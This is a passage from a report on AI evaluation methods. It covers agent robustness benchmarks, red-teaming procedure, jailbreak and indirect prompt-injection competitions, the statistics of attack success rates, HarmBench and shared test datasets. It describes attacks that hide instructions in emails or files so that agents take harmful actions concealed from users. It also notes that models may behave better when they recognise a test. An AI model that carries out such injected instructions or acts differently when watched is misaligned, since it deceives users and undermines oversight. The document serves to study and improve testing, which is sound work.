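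Testing one change at a time also overstates how robust agents are. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes. At medium severity, the success rate averaged 44.8 per cent with both changes in a pair and 62.1 per cent with only the more damaging one. At heavy severity, the averages were 20.0 and 29.2 per cent.

These tasks each involve a single tool call. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models on long tasks from two existing benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents covers professional work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon's tasks use many software tools. The researchers changed one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, information carried over from earlier work, or the descriptions of the tools. Each change removed something needed, added something irrelevant or inserted an error, giving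 12 kinds of change. When information was removed, a simulated user would supply it if the agent asked, which is a better solution to the missing-temperature problem.

The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, relative losses of 22 and 26 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of the ten models on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, 88.0, but fell to seventh, with 47.0, on the altered ones. GPT-5.6-Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6. A buyer who looked only at the unaltered scores would have picked the wrong model for messy conditions. Relative loss can also mislead, since Kimi-K3 lost the least of any model, 2.5 per cent, but its unaltered score was just 40.0. A standard should require both the unaltered score and the relative loss.

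Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 13 tasks that the model had completed in their original form. In 27 of these runs, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. The most common first mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the result.

These figures come from a small sample of 25 tasks per benchmark. The Toolathlon tasks were those for which all the runs finished within the computing budget, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, a score of 32 per cent, or eight successes in 25, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 52 per cent. The model also ran each version of a task only once. Xu and colleagues attribute any difference within a pair to the change they made, but some of the 30 failures might have happened on a second run of the unaltered task. The average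 losses are more reliable, because they combine ten models and 300 altered runs for each model on each benchmark.

Results also depend heavily on the test protocol. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent and found that most of their 15 models coped almost perfectly, but many still had trouble with rephrased instructions. In Zheng and colleagues' *ToolRobustBench*, faults during the run did more harm than rewording. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent in the middle of a longer task can simply try the tool again, whereas *ToolRobustBench* required the model to classify the fault, decide whether to retry and give the correct final result. Although both tests measure "robustness to tool faults", a reader would learn very little from comparing their scores.

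Severity has no common scale either. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a "heavy" fault setting means 25 to 30 per cent of tool calls fail. Zheng and colleagues grade severity by adding up points for each way they degrade the information. Two laboratories that report results under "heavy" conditions may therefore be describing very different tests.

### Which combinations of conditions the test data contain

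An average over test cases gives little information about conditions that never occur in them. NIST has a method for finding such gaps, called combinatorial coverage. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft NIST white paper, explains how to measure it and cites the Commission's call for a new type of testing.

The tester lists the conditions that might matter and the values each can take, and then counts how many combinations of values appear in at least one test. With $n$ conditions, $v$ values for each, and combinations of $t$ conditions at a time, the number of possible combinations is

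$$\binom{n}{t} v^t$$

The white paper's example has four yes-or-no conditions, which form six pairs. Each pair has four combinations of values, making 24 in all. The example test set contains 19 of them, a coverage of 79 per cent. If the first condition is snow and the second is bright sun, one of the five missing combinations is snow in bright sun. A test set for the vehicle finder could easily have this gap, with plenty of snowy photographs taken under cloud and plenty of sunny ones taken on dry ground, but none showing the glare of sun on snow.

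The case for counting pairs and triples comes from studies of ordinary software, which found that one or two conditions trigger most failures and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. Accidents with automated driving suggest something similar. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, mention one involving a white truck against a bright sky (two conditions) and another in which a car missed road markings because of its angle, the rain and the direction of the sun (three). These are anecdotes, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for neural networks in general.

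Even careful engineers leave gaps in their tests. NIST's method showed that nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software missed some pairs of conditions. Tests that engineers wrote by hand for the train maker Bombardier covered 78.6 per cent of pairs on average, but only 57 per cent of triples.

Testing every pair of values takes far fewer photographs than testing every full combination. Ten conditions with three values each can occur in 59,049 ways, but there are only 405 pairs of values, and each photograph covers 45 of them. The method also needs no access to the model. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies it to cases where whoever supplies the test data has no rights to the model, which may be true of an independent testing body. Comparing the combinations in the training data with those in a new place of use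 can also show in advance which ones are missing from training.

Coverage measures whether the data includes a combination of conditions, not whether the system handles it. One photograph of a snowy, sunny road counts as full coverage of that pair, but it is far too few to estimate a failure rate. In a pilot study, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (2025), Lanus, Lee and colleagues found that an uneven spread of combinations could raise performance as well as lower it, and that adding more data might not remove the effect. Coverage also includes only the conditions that someone thought to list. It is best used as a minimum requirement, with testers publishing their list of conditions, the share of pairs covered and the pairs they left out.

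### Dioptra: measuring the damage from attacks

Testing against attacks is difficult because so many experiments are possible. Ten attacks, five defences, four models and three datasets make 600 combinations, and a result from one may not hold for another. NIST built Dioptra, a free software platform, to make such experiments easier to organise and repeat. It released the platform in July 2024 to help users and developers measure how much certain attacks degrade an AI system.

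A tester measures a model's performance on a dataset, runs an attack, and measures again. The tester can then add a defence and repeat the comparison. In a hypothetical example, a street-sign classifier gets 96 per cent of signs right without an attack and 20 per cent under attack. Adding a defence raises its accuracy under attack to 60 per cent but lowers its accuracy on ordinary signs to 93 per cent. All four numbers matter to a buyer, because the defended classifier misreads more ordinary signs every day, even when nobody is attacking it.

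NIST's *Why Dioptra* describes three kinds of attack: altering the input, corrupting the training data, and querying a model to extract its training data or parameters. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, NIST originally built Dioptra for image classifiers, though users can adapt it to other systems such as speech recognition.

Dioptra's most useful feature for a standard is record-keeping. It saves snapshots of the materials and keeps the full history of each experiment, so a second laboratory can repeat the work. *Dioptra Test Platform*, the government's catalogue entry, lists developers, buyers and auditors among the intended users. The tester still chooses the attacks and decides how much damage is acceptable. Two laboratories could both use Dioptra, keep perfect records and reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one chose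 weaker attacks.

### What a pass is worth

The $3/n$ rule for $n$ independent tests without a failure closely approximates the exact limit, $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.299 per cent. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures, and the shop's agent, with 10,000 conversations a day, would fail about 30 times a day. One failure in the 1,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.47 per cent, and two to about 0.63 per cent.

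Testing alone cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

The calculation also requires the tests to be independent, and robustness tests often aren't. A tester might take 50 refund requests and write 20 versions of each. If the agent handles either every version of a request correctly or none of them, those 1,000 tests provide only as much information as 50, and the limit rises from 0.3 per cent to 5.8 per cent. Zheng and colleagues ran 2,016 altered tests on each model, but all were derived from 48 starting tasks.

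A pass is also weaker evidence if suppliers can retake the test and publish only their best result. A system that fails 3 times in 1,000 on average has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 tests without a failure. If its supplier can try 20 times, with fresh tests each time, the chance of at least one run without a failure is 64 per cent. A standard should therefore require suppliers to report every attempt.

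The limit doesn't apply to attackers, and it holds for ordinary use only if the tests resemble that use. In guidance for defence evaluators, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) explains that a larger test set reduces random error in the result, but only a set with the right variety of conditions, in the right proportions, removes bias. Suppose the vehicle finder passes 1,000 tests, none of them in snow, and is then used where a tenth of the photographs show snow. If it fails on half of those, it will fail 50,000 times in a million uses, and another 100,000 tests without snow would not have revealed the problem. Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators to tell a system's operators which conditions the tests covered, so that the operators know where the result applies.

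## Red-team exercises and how their findings become benchmark items

The people or programs in a red-team exercise adjust their approach as they learn how the system reacts, which makes the exercise good at finding failures but poor at counting them. To get counts that laboratories can compare, someone has to turn the findings into fixed test items, which can't adapt to the system as a live search does.

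### From threat model to report

Red-teaming came to AI from computer security, where teams have long rehearsed attacks on the organisations that hire them. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teams should adopt that field's procedures. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers reported planning with the host organisation before the attack, and none of the security papers reported attacking an AI component.

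An exercise starts with a threat model, which describes the attacker the team will imitate. For the shop's customer-service agent, the attacker might be a customer with an ordinary account who wants a refund that the rules exclude. This customer can send emails and upload documents, can't see the agent's instructions, and gives up after 100 messages. Changing any of these details changes what the result means.

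The team and the shop then agree on rules of engagement. These set out which systems the team may touch, what it must never do, whom it tells about a failure and when it may publish. They should also protect the team from legal action because, according to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading model providers often don't protect good-faith researchers. In the shop's case, the team would attack a copy of the agent set up with fake accounts and a payment system that records refunds without sending money.

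Both sides also need to define success before the attack begins. They can check the payment log to see whether the agent paid an excluded refund, but they need a written definition of "behaved inappropriately" to decide whether it did.

Real attackers take the easiest way in, so a red team should test the whole system. If a customer can get a refund by guessing a clerk's password, it hardly matters whether the AI agent resists clever wording. Sinha and colleagues criticise AI red teams for focusing on the model and pursuing small gains in attack success rate without asking what damage the attacks would cause.

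In the report, the team demonstrates each failure and argues for how serious it is, and the host works on a remedy. Many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so the remedy may have to limit the damage. For example, payment software can block any refund above $100, whatever the agent requests. Other companies may also need to know about the weakness. Researchers who extracted training data from a model told OpenAI, which patched the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

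### Experts, crowds and programs

A small expert team can tailor its attacks to one system. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes such an exercise by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The team attacked an agent running on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 by hiding instructions in the material it read. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. The team then developed new attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on the others, where the best one worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated settings, so they didn't depend on the details of that office.

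A public competition brings in many more ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one with 464 participants, a $40,000 prize pool, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a file. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios they also had to keep the user from noticing, since users tend to read only an agent's final reply.

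Two judges decided most cases. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with a threshold of 7. The organisers based that threshold on experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

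Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to one-step attacks, because participants knew more than a real attacker usually would. This is a reasonable argument about knowledge, but it doesn't account for effort or skill. Participants were still finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate when the competition ended, and the reported rates average over beginners and experts. A skilled attacker with more time could therefore succeed more often than these rates suggest.

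In automated red-teaming, a program writes attacks, sends them, scores the replies and often revises its next attempt. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red-teaming as slow, costly and inconsistent, and automation as a way to test more often and more widely. But a program tries only the kinds of attack its method can generate. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models and found that every method did poorly against at least one model, and every model against at least one method.

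### Why success rates are hard to compare

The usual summary of an exercise is its attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. In practice, researchers often mean the share of goals that an attacker reached, however many attempts each goal took. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

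If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$ = 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 1 per cent with one attempt and 63 per cent with 100. Whoever sets the number of permitted attempts can therefore raise or lower the reported success rate without any change to the system.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, argue that many published comparisons fail for similar reasons. They say two success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and estimate them accurately.

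One of their examples breaks the first condition. Researchers had reported that their new attack on a Llama 2 chat model succeeded 89 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for an established one. They drew one response per request for the established attack but 392 for their own, of which they judged only the one that looked most harmful. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time. Because the new attack had so many more chances, the comparison gives no evidence that it is better.

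Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repetition without an attack. They sent each harmful request, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness of its responses set high. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 sophisticated attacks on the same model had scored 88 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who claims that an attack works should first show that it beats plain repetition.

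The formula can also mislead because requests differ in difficulty. If 100 requests each have a 1 per cent chance of success per try, about 63 per cent of them will have succeeded at least once after 100 tries each. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average success rate on a single try is also 1 per cent, but it is still 1 per cent after 100 tries. CAISI's result fell between these extremes. When it repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every case had a 57 per cent chance on each try, the rate would have reached almost exactly 100 per cent. The attacks evidently kept failing in some cases, so a report should give the results for each task as well as the average.

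The number of attempts allowed can even change which attack looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. On one model, a method that keeps rewriting the request beat one based on a fictional story by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting method was allowed up to 25 responses and the story method only one. When both were allowed at most five, the rewriting method trailed by 50 points. The researchers also changed how the rewriting method searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

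People can also summarise one set of results in several accurate ways. Participants in the public competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. They succeeded in 3.2 per cent of attempts, or 12.8 per cent of submissions, and broke 100 per cent of the models.

#### Judges and requests

The judge often causes breaches of the second condition. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and scored the replies in different ways. A simple check for refusal phrases counted 96.0 per cent of the cases as successes, while a language model that assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 2.7 per cent. For one of the three target models, 31 of 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. The researchers didn't check the language model's verdicts against human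 labels, so the 2.7 per cent figure may also be wrong, but the translated replies show that 96.0 per cent is far too high.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $s$ is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ is the share of harmless responses it wrongly counts as successes, the reported rate will on average be

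$$A = s\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. The reported rates are 60 and 46 per cent because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The first figure fits a judge with a true positive rate of $s=0.9$ and a false positive rate of $f=0.3$, and the second fits one with $s=0.76$ and $f=0.16$. A tester who has measured both error rates can recover the true rate from the reported rate $A$ by computing $(A-f)/(s-f)$, which gives 50 per cent for both systems. Measuring the error rates requires people to label a sample of responses from each system.

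The requests can also be invalid, since a model that answers a permitted question hasn't failed. One study reported high success rates for prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including a category on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

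The shop can't tell from a success rate, even a well-measured one, how often its customers will meet the failure. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) assigns the task of measuring that to field testing, which observes ordinary use, and the task of finding failures to red teams.

### What a clean result proves

A failure that the red team can reproduce proves that the system can fail that way. Proving this doesn't require a success rate, and it is the least disputed use of red-teaming. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much such a result should change anyone's beliefs about the system.

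Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one, its rate of harmful responses is an elevated $p$, and under the other it is half that. If a tester sends $n$ independent prompts and sees no harmful response, the odds in favour of the elevated rate change by the factor

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

AdvBench, an older public list, contains 520 harmful requests. If $p$ is 1 per cent, someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should, after a clean run on AdvBench, put the chance of the elevated rate at about 7 per cent. If $p$ is 0.1 per cent, the same clean run lowers that chance only from 50 to about 44 per cent. The table shows how many prompts Kaur's calculation requires for stronger claims.

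| What the clean run should achieve | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of happening at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur used these calculations to audit eight published test suites, working from the number of items in each suite and assumed harm rates, without running new tests on models. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, most of the suites are large enough for a run with no failures to be informative. They are much worse at comparing two models. If one model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and another on 0.5 per cent, the suites would have a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An 80 per cent chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

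The audit probably overrates AdvBench. Kaur treats its 520 requests as independent and concludes that it meets the first three requirements for a 1 per cent rate. But Mazeika and colleagues found only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, or about nine requests for each. Kaur gives the standard correction for such clusters, $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$, where $m$ is the number of requests per cluster and $\rho$ is how strongly their results are correlated. With a mild $\rho$ of 0.1, the 520 requests provide about as much information as 290 independent ones, which is just below the 299 in the table and well below the 458.

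Kaur's most striking claim is that a clean run can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts, this holds whenever $p$ is above about 0.13 per cent, but for most of that range it is less surprising than it sounds. At 1 per cent, the model with the elevated rate should fail about five times and the other between two and three times. A single failure is then evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges, and no failures is better evidence for it. A single failure favours the elevated rate, and a clean run favours the lower rate more strongly, only when $p$ is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent.

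For adaptive exercises, Kaur replaces the harm rate with $q_1$, how often the whole procedure finds the failure in a system that has the problem, and $q_0$, how often it reports one in an acceptable system. A clean exercise, one that finds no failure, multiplies the odds of a problem by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, both illustrative values, the odds fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that when $p$ is 0.1 per cent. If $q_0$ were 0.85 instead, the odds would fall only to two thirds, because the procedure would report a failure in nearly every system.

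A tester can learn a good deal from an unsuccessful search if they know how good the searchers are. The shop could plant a weakness in a copy of its agent and ask several teams to look for it. If nine out of ten find it, $q_1$ is around 0.9 for weaknesses of that kind. Each team's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team sent a hundred messages, because every message builds on the last. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers find the planted weakness. The planted weakness may be easier to find than a real one, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will make the searchers look more reliable than they are.

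Reports also need to specify what was counted. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number of harmful responses. Users needed that number because responses are what they receive. Kaur's proposed template includes the unit of counting, the number of responses per prompt, the confidence limits and the claim that the result supports, and laboratories already have most of these figures.

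### Turning one finding into test items

Suppose a red-teamer uploads a document that misstates the shop's policy, and the shop's agent pays a refund that the real policy excludes. The shop fixes the problem and wants to know if it comes back.

The team first has to reproduce the failure on a fresh copy of the same system version, with the same settings. If the attack works in 6 of 20 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. If it works in none, the finding may still be real, because an attack that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row.

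Next, the team describes the behaviour separately from the attack. A description such as "pays a refund that the rules exclude after reading a customer's document" still applies when the attack's original wording no longer works. HarmBench likewise has 510 items that describe harmful behaviours, and each attack method supplies its own prompts, so researchers can use the same behaviours to test attacks invented later. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the items by hand, guided by AI companies' usage policies, rather than collecting them from exercises.

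They sorted the behaviours in two ways. By subject, there are seven categories:

- cybercrime
- chemical and biological weapons and drugs
- copyright
- misinformation
- harassment
- illegal activities
- general harm.

HarmBench has 510 items, of which 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background material and 110 come with an image. It excludes behaviours that many people would want for good reasons, such as writing encryption software. Adding background material makes items more realistic. In a small trial, one of the researchers spent ten minutes per item looking for the answers with a search engine, and found them for half of a sample from AdvBench but for none of the HarmBench items with background material.

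The team then writes variants with other products, amounts and document types. It should include harmless versions, such as a document that supports a refund the customer is owed. Otherwise an agent that refuses every refund would get a perfect score.

The items also need a scoring rule. The payment log is enough to score the refund item, but text is harder to score. In HarmBench, a response counts as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if its code contains errors. This separates a model's willingness from its skill, although a failed attempt does less damage than a working one. For copyright, software instead checks whether the response contains the protected text. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the maximum length of responses, after finding that this setting alone could change some success rates by up to 30 per cent.

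If a program does the judging, people have to check it. HarmBench's judge is a version of Llama 2 trained on GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with human labels 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent for a check that looks for refusal phrases. People sometimes disagree with one another, so their labels need checking too. Mazeika and colleagues also tried to fool the judge with harmless paragraphs, harmful text about something else, and replies that began with a refusal and then complied. It judged about 96 per cent of these correctly.

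This accuracy is good enough when attacks often succeed, but not when they rarely do. Suppose the true success rate is 1 per cent, and the judge correctly flags 95 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless replies. The measured success rate will be 5.9 per cent, and about five out of six flagged replies will be harmless. When failures are rare, people need to read every flagged reply.

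The team also decides which items to publish. HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences and 410 for the final test, and developers may not tune their methods on the test set. It also provides a second, weaker judge for use during development, so that nobody trains an attack to exploit the main judge's mistakes. This protects the test only partly, because the second judge shares 26 of the main judge's 41 errors on the human-labelled examples. The shop should keep all variants of a finding on the same side of the split. If half the variants were public, a supplier could train on them and pass the held-out half without fixing the underlying weakness.

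Finally, each item needs a retirement date. The shop might review the refund items every six months, or sooner if it changes its refund rules or the agent's tools. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter with new competitions.

Their benchmark also shows how the selection of items can distort a comparison between models. It contains 2,679 attacks, with up to nine successful ones for each combination of model and behaviour. Each of the 13 models is therefore tested on some attacks that were included because they beat it. A new model is not, so it may score better without being more robust. A fairer comparison would test each of the 13 models only on attacks that people developed against other models.

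### How the use of HarmBench has changed

HarmBench standardised the evaluation of automated attacks in 2024, when Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation methods in earlier work. Researchers still use it, though not always as its makers intended. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) uses 50 AdvBench requests for its main comparison and HarmBench, with its official judge, as a second check. The check's 80 items are the text items from HarmBench's development set, which attack designers may freely tune on. *JailBound* (2026) credits HarmBench with making direct comparisons possible, but argues that such benchmarks have mostly added coverage and done little to map where and why a model's defences fail.

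HarmBench has also become less sensitive as models have improved. Kaur calculates that its 400 text items would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent less than a fifth of the time. At rates that low, the judge's own errors could outnumber the real failures. The standard procedure also takes the model's single most predictable response to each prompt, which gives repeatable results but misses failures that appear only when a prompt is repeated. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2, a model from the same period, with 50 unaltered requests, and it refused them all when asked once. When they made each request 100 times, their language-model judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. HarmBench also covers only chat, so it doesn't test the payments that the shop's agent makes.

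A newer benchmark deals with some of these problems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that anyone can download, using 264 harmful prompts with and without jailbreaks. The score is the difference in the rate of unsafe responses, which separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary weaknesses. Jailbreaks raised that rate from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, a difference of 7.57 percentage points. The designers don't publish the attacks, and they calibrated the automated judges against human labels.

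Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the altered requests, or the judges may have made mistakes. Maple and colleagues found that their judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. The benchmark also leaves out agents and multi-turn attacks, so the shop still couldn't learn much from it about refunds.

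### What a fixed list loses

A fixed list of attacks can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find by trying something else after a failure. In CAISI's exercise, the October 2024 model resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, so a test using only those attacks would have shown a clear improvement without revealing the weakness that the adapted attacks exposed.

Training a model against known attacks can also make it look safer than it is. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist one kind of automated attack, which then succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent against a comparable Llama 2 model. The gain was smaller against attacks that worked differently, so a benchmark containing only the first kind would have greatly overstated the model's safety.

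The best defense of fixed lists is that they are cheap. The shop can't hire a red team every time its supplier updates the model, but it can run a few hundred items overnight. The return of an old failure is reason enough to call the team back. A large gap between results on the old items and on freshly written variants is also reason enough, since it suggests that the model has learned the items but still has the weakness. A score close to zero should also prompt a new exercise, because the list can no longer be used to distinguish a good model from a better one.

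The choice of attacks affects how well the list works as a warning. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks which beat the more robust models in the public competition often worked on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. Attacks taken from weak models would stop working while newer models were still vulnerable to stronger ones, so the items should come from attacks on the strongest models available.

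The shop also needs to run some exercises on fixed dates, regardless of the overnight scores, to look for attacks that nobody has tried yet. It should run an extra one whenever the agent gets a new power, such as issuing gift cards.

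## Shared exemplar datasets: the case for them and the ways they fail

Once the shop has a few hundred test items, it can check its own agent overnight. It still can't tell whether a rival supplier's agent would do better, because the rival tests on different items. To compare the agents, both could run the same exemplar dataset, a reference set of test cases that shows what a sound test of a given failure looks like. Such sets have worked well for fingerprint software and for tools that look for security flaws. They are harder to use for AI because a model can learn the test items.

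### What older reference sets achieved

Supporters of sharing say that common data make results comparable, spare small testers the cost of building a test, give vague requirements a concrete meaning, and let outsiders repeat a result. NIST has run shared tests for decades, including one on speaker recognition since 1996, so we can check these claims against its record.

Tests of fingerprint software support the claim that shared datasets make results comparable. Some programs reduce a fingerprint to a template, a compact record of its features, and others compare templates. In NIST's MINEX III test, companies submit their programs and NIST runs them all. The results determine whether a program complies with the requirements for US government identity cards. NIST also evaluates face recognition software from competing vendors, to help determine where and how best to use it. Fingerprint comparisons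 have a definite right answer, because two prints either come from the same finger or don't. Many AI tests lack this advantage. For example, shops have different refund rules, so a shared set of test cases about refunds could be used to compare AI agents only on the rules that the shops have in common.

Shared datasets also save money. To build SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, OpenAI collected three independent reviews of each of 1,699 candidate tasks, about 5,100 reviews in all. A small tester could not afford that. But mistakes in a shared set affect everyone who uses it, and SWE-bench Verified turned out to have many.

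The best precedent for the other two claims is NIST's Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), a public collection of more than 80,000 test cases for tools that search programs for security flaws. In each flawed program, NIST highlights the offending lines and labels the flaw with a number from a standard list of weaknesses. SARD's Test Suite 45 makes the vague requirement "finds security flaws" concrete with 75 cases that check a tool against numbered requirements in a published specification.

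SARD also includes repaired versions of flawed programs, to measure false alarms. However, its labels don't always cover every flaw in a program. Case 1777 illustrates a password written into the code, but the program also calls an unsafe function that lets an attacker overflow its memory. A tool that reports the overflow is right, but a careless scorer would count that report as a false alarm.

NIST never changes a test case once it is in SARD. If someone finds a mistake, NIST marks the case as deprecated, adds a reference to a corrected version and keeps the old one, so a researcher can rerun a ten-year-old experiment on the same code.

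SARD is useful because it is public and permanent. It can be both because tuning an ordinary flaw-finding tool to its cases takes deliberate work. The same openness and permanence can ruin an AI benchmark, since a language model trains on a large part of the public web and may take in the benchmark's questions and answers without anybody intending it.

One older project, TrojAI, comes close to an exemplar dataset for an AI failure. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsors the project. Researchers try to detect backdoors in image and language models that NIST generates. Because NIST plants the backdoors, it knows which models contain them, and publishing the models doesn't expose a weakness in anyone's product.

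### Proposals for defence benchmarks

Two Washington organisations have called for a shared collection of military benchmarks. The Commission made a similar request in 2020, for a common testing framework at the Department of Defense. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts 54 benchmarking studies on language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 per cent concern defence, and most of those deal with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. The count comes from a simple search of a public archive, so it misses any classified work, but outside researchers can't use classified benchmarks.

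CSIS proposes a Defense Benchmarking Suite that academics, nonprofits, companies and government would build together. It would include realistic test environments, common protocols and "uplift" studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI. Such a study might show that a planning tool saves officers an hour but leads them to overlook more options. Testing the tool alone would not reveal this. CSIS also wants the suite to include competing benchmarks, which is sensible while nobody knows which tests predict success in the field, but makes results harder to compare.

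The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* focuses more on purchasing. It recommends a central repository under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, an extra $10 million for testing and research, and tests of vendors' products before the department awards a contract. An internal team would red-team the products, and testing would continue after deployment to catch any decline in performance.

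If contracts depended on test scores, vendors would have equally strong reasons to take the tests seriously and to train on any test items they could get. A military repository would therefore have to keep the items used to award contracts away from bidders. Two current designs, one from industry and one from government, do this in different ways.

### AILuminate: a practice set and a hidden set

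AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 members that develops AI benchmarks. Version 1.0, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy, self-harm and unqualified medical or legal advice. Three suppliers wrote the prompts. Some prompts imitate a user who asks directly for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

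MLCommons divided 24,000 prompts at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and uses it for grading. It also holds prompts in reserve to rotate into the official set and to watch for signs that developers have trained to the test.

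Dividing the prompts at random helps reveal cheating, because a system trained on the practice prompts should do better on those than on the official ones. If a system gives a violating response to 5 per cent of prompts, chance alone will produce a gap of more than about 0.55 percentage points between the two sets only one time in twenty. For a single hazard, with 1,000 prompts in each set, the threshold is about 1.9 points. Both thresholds should be slightly higher, because suppliers could write some prompts as variants of others, which would make the results not fully independent.

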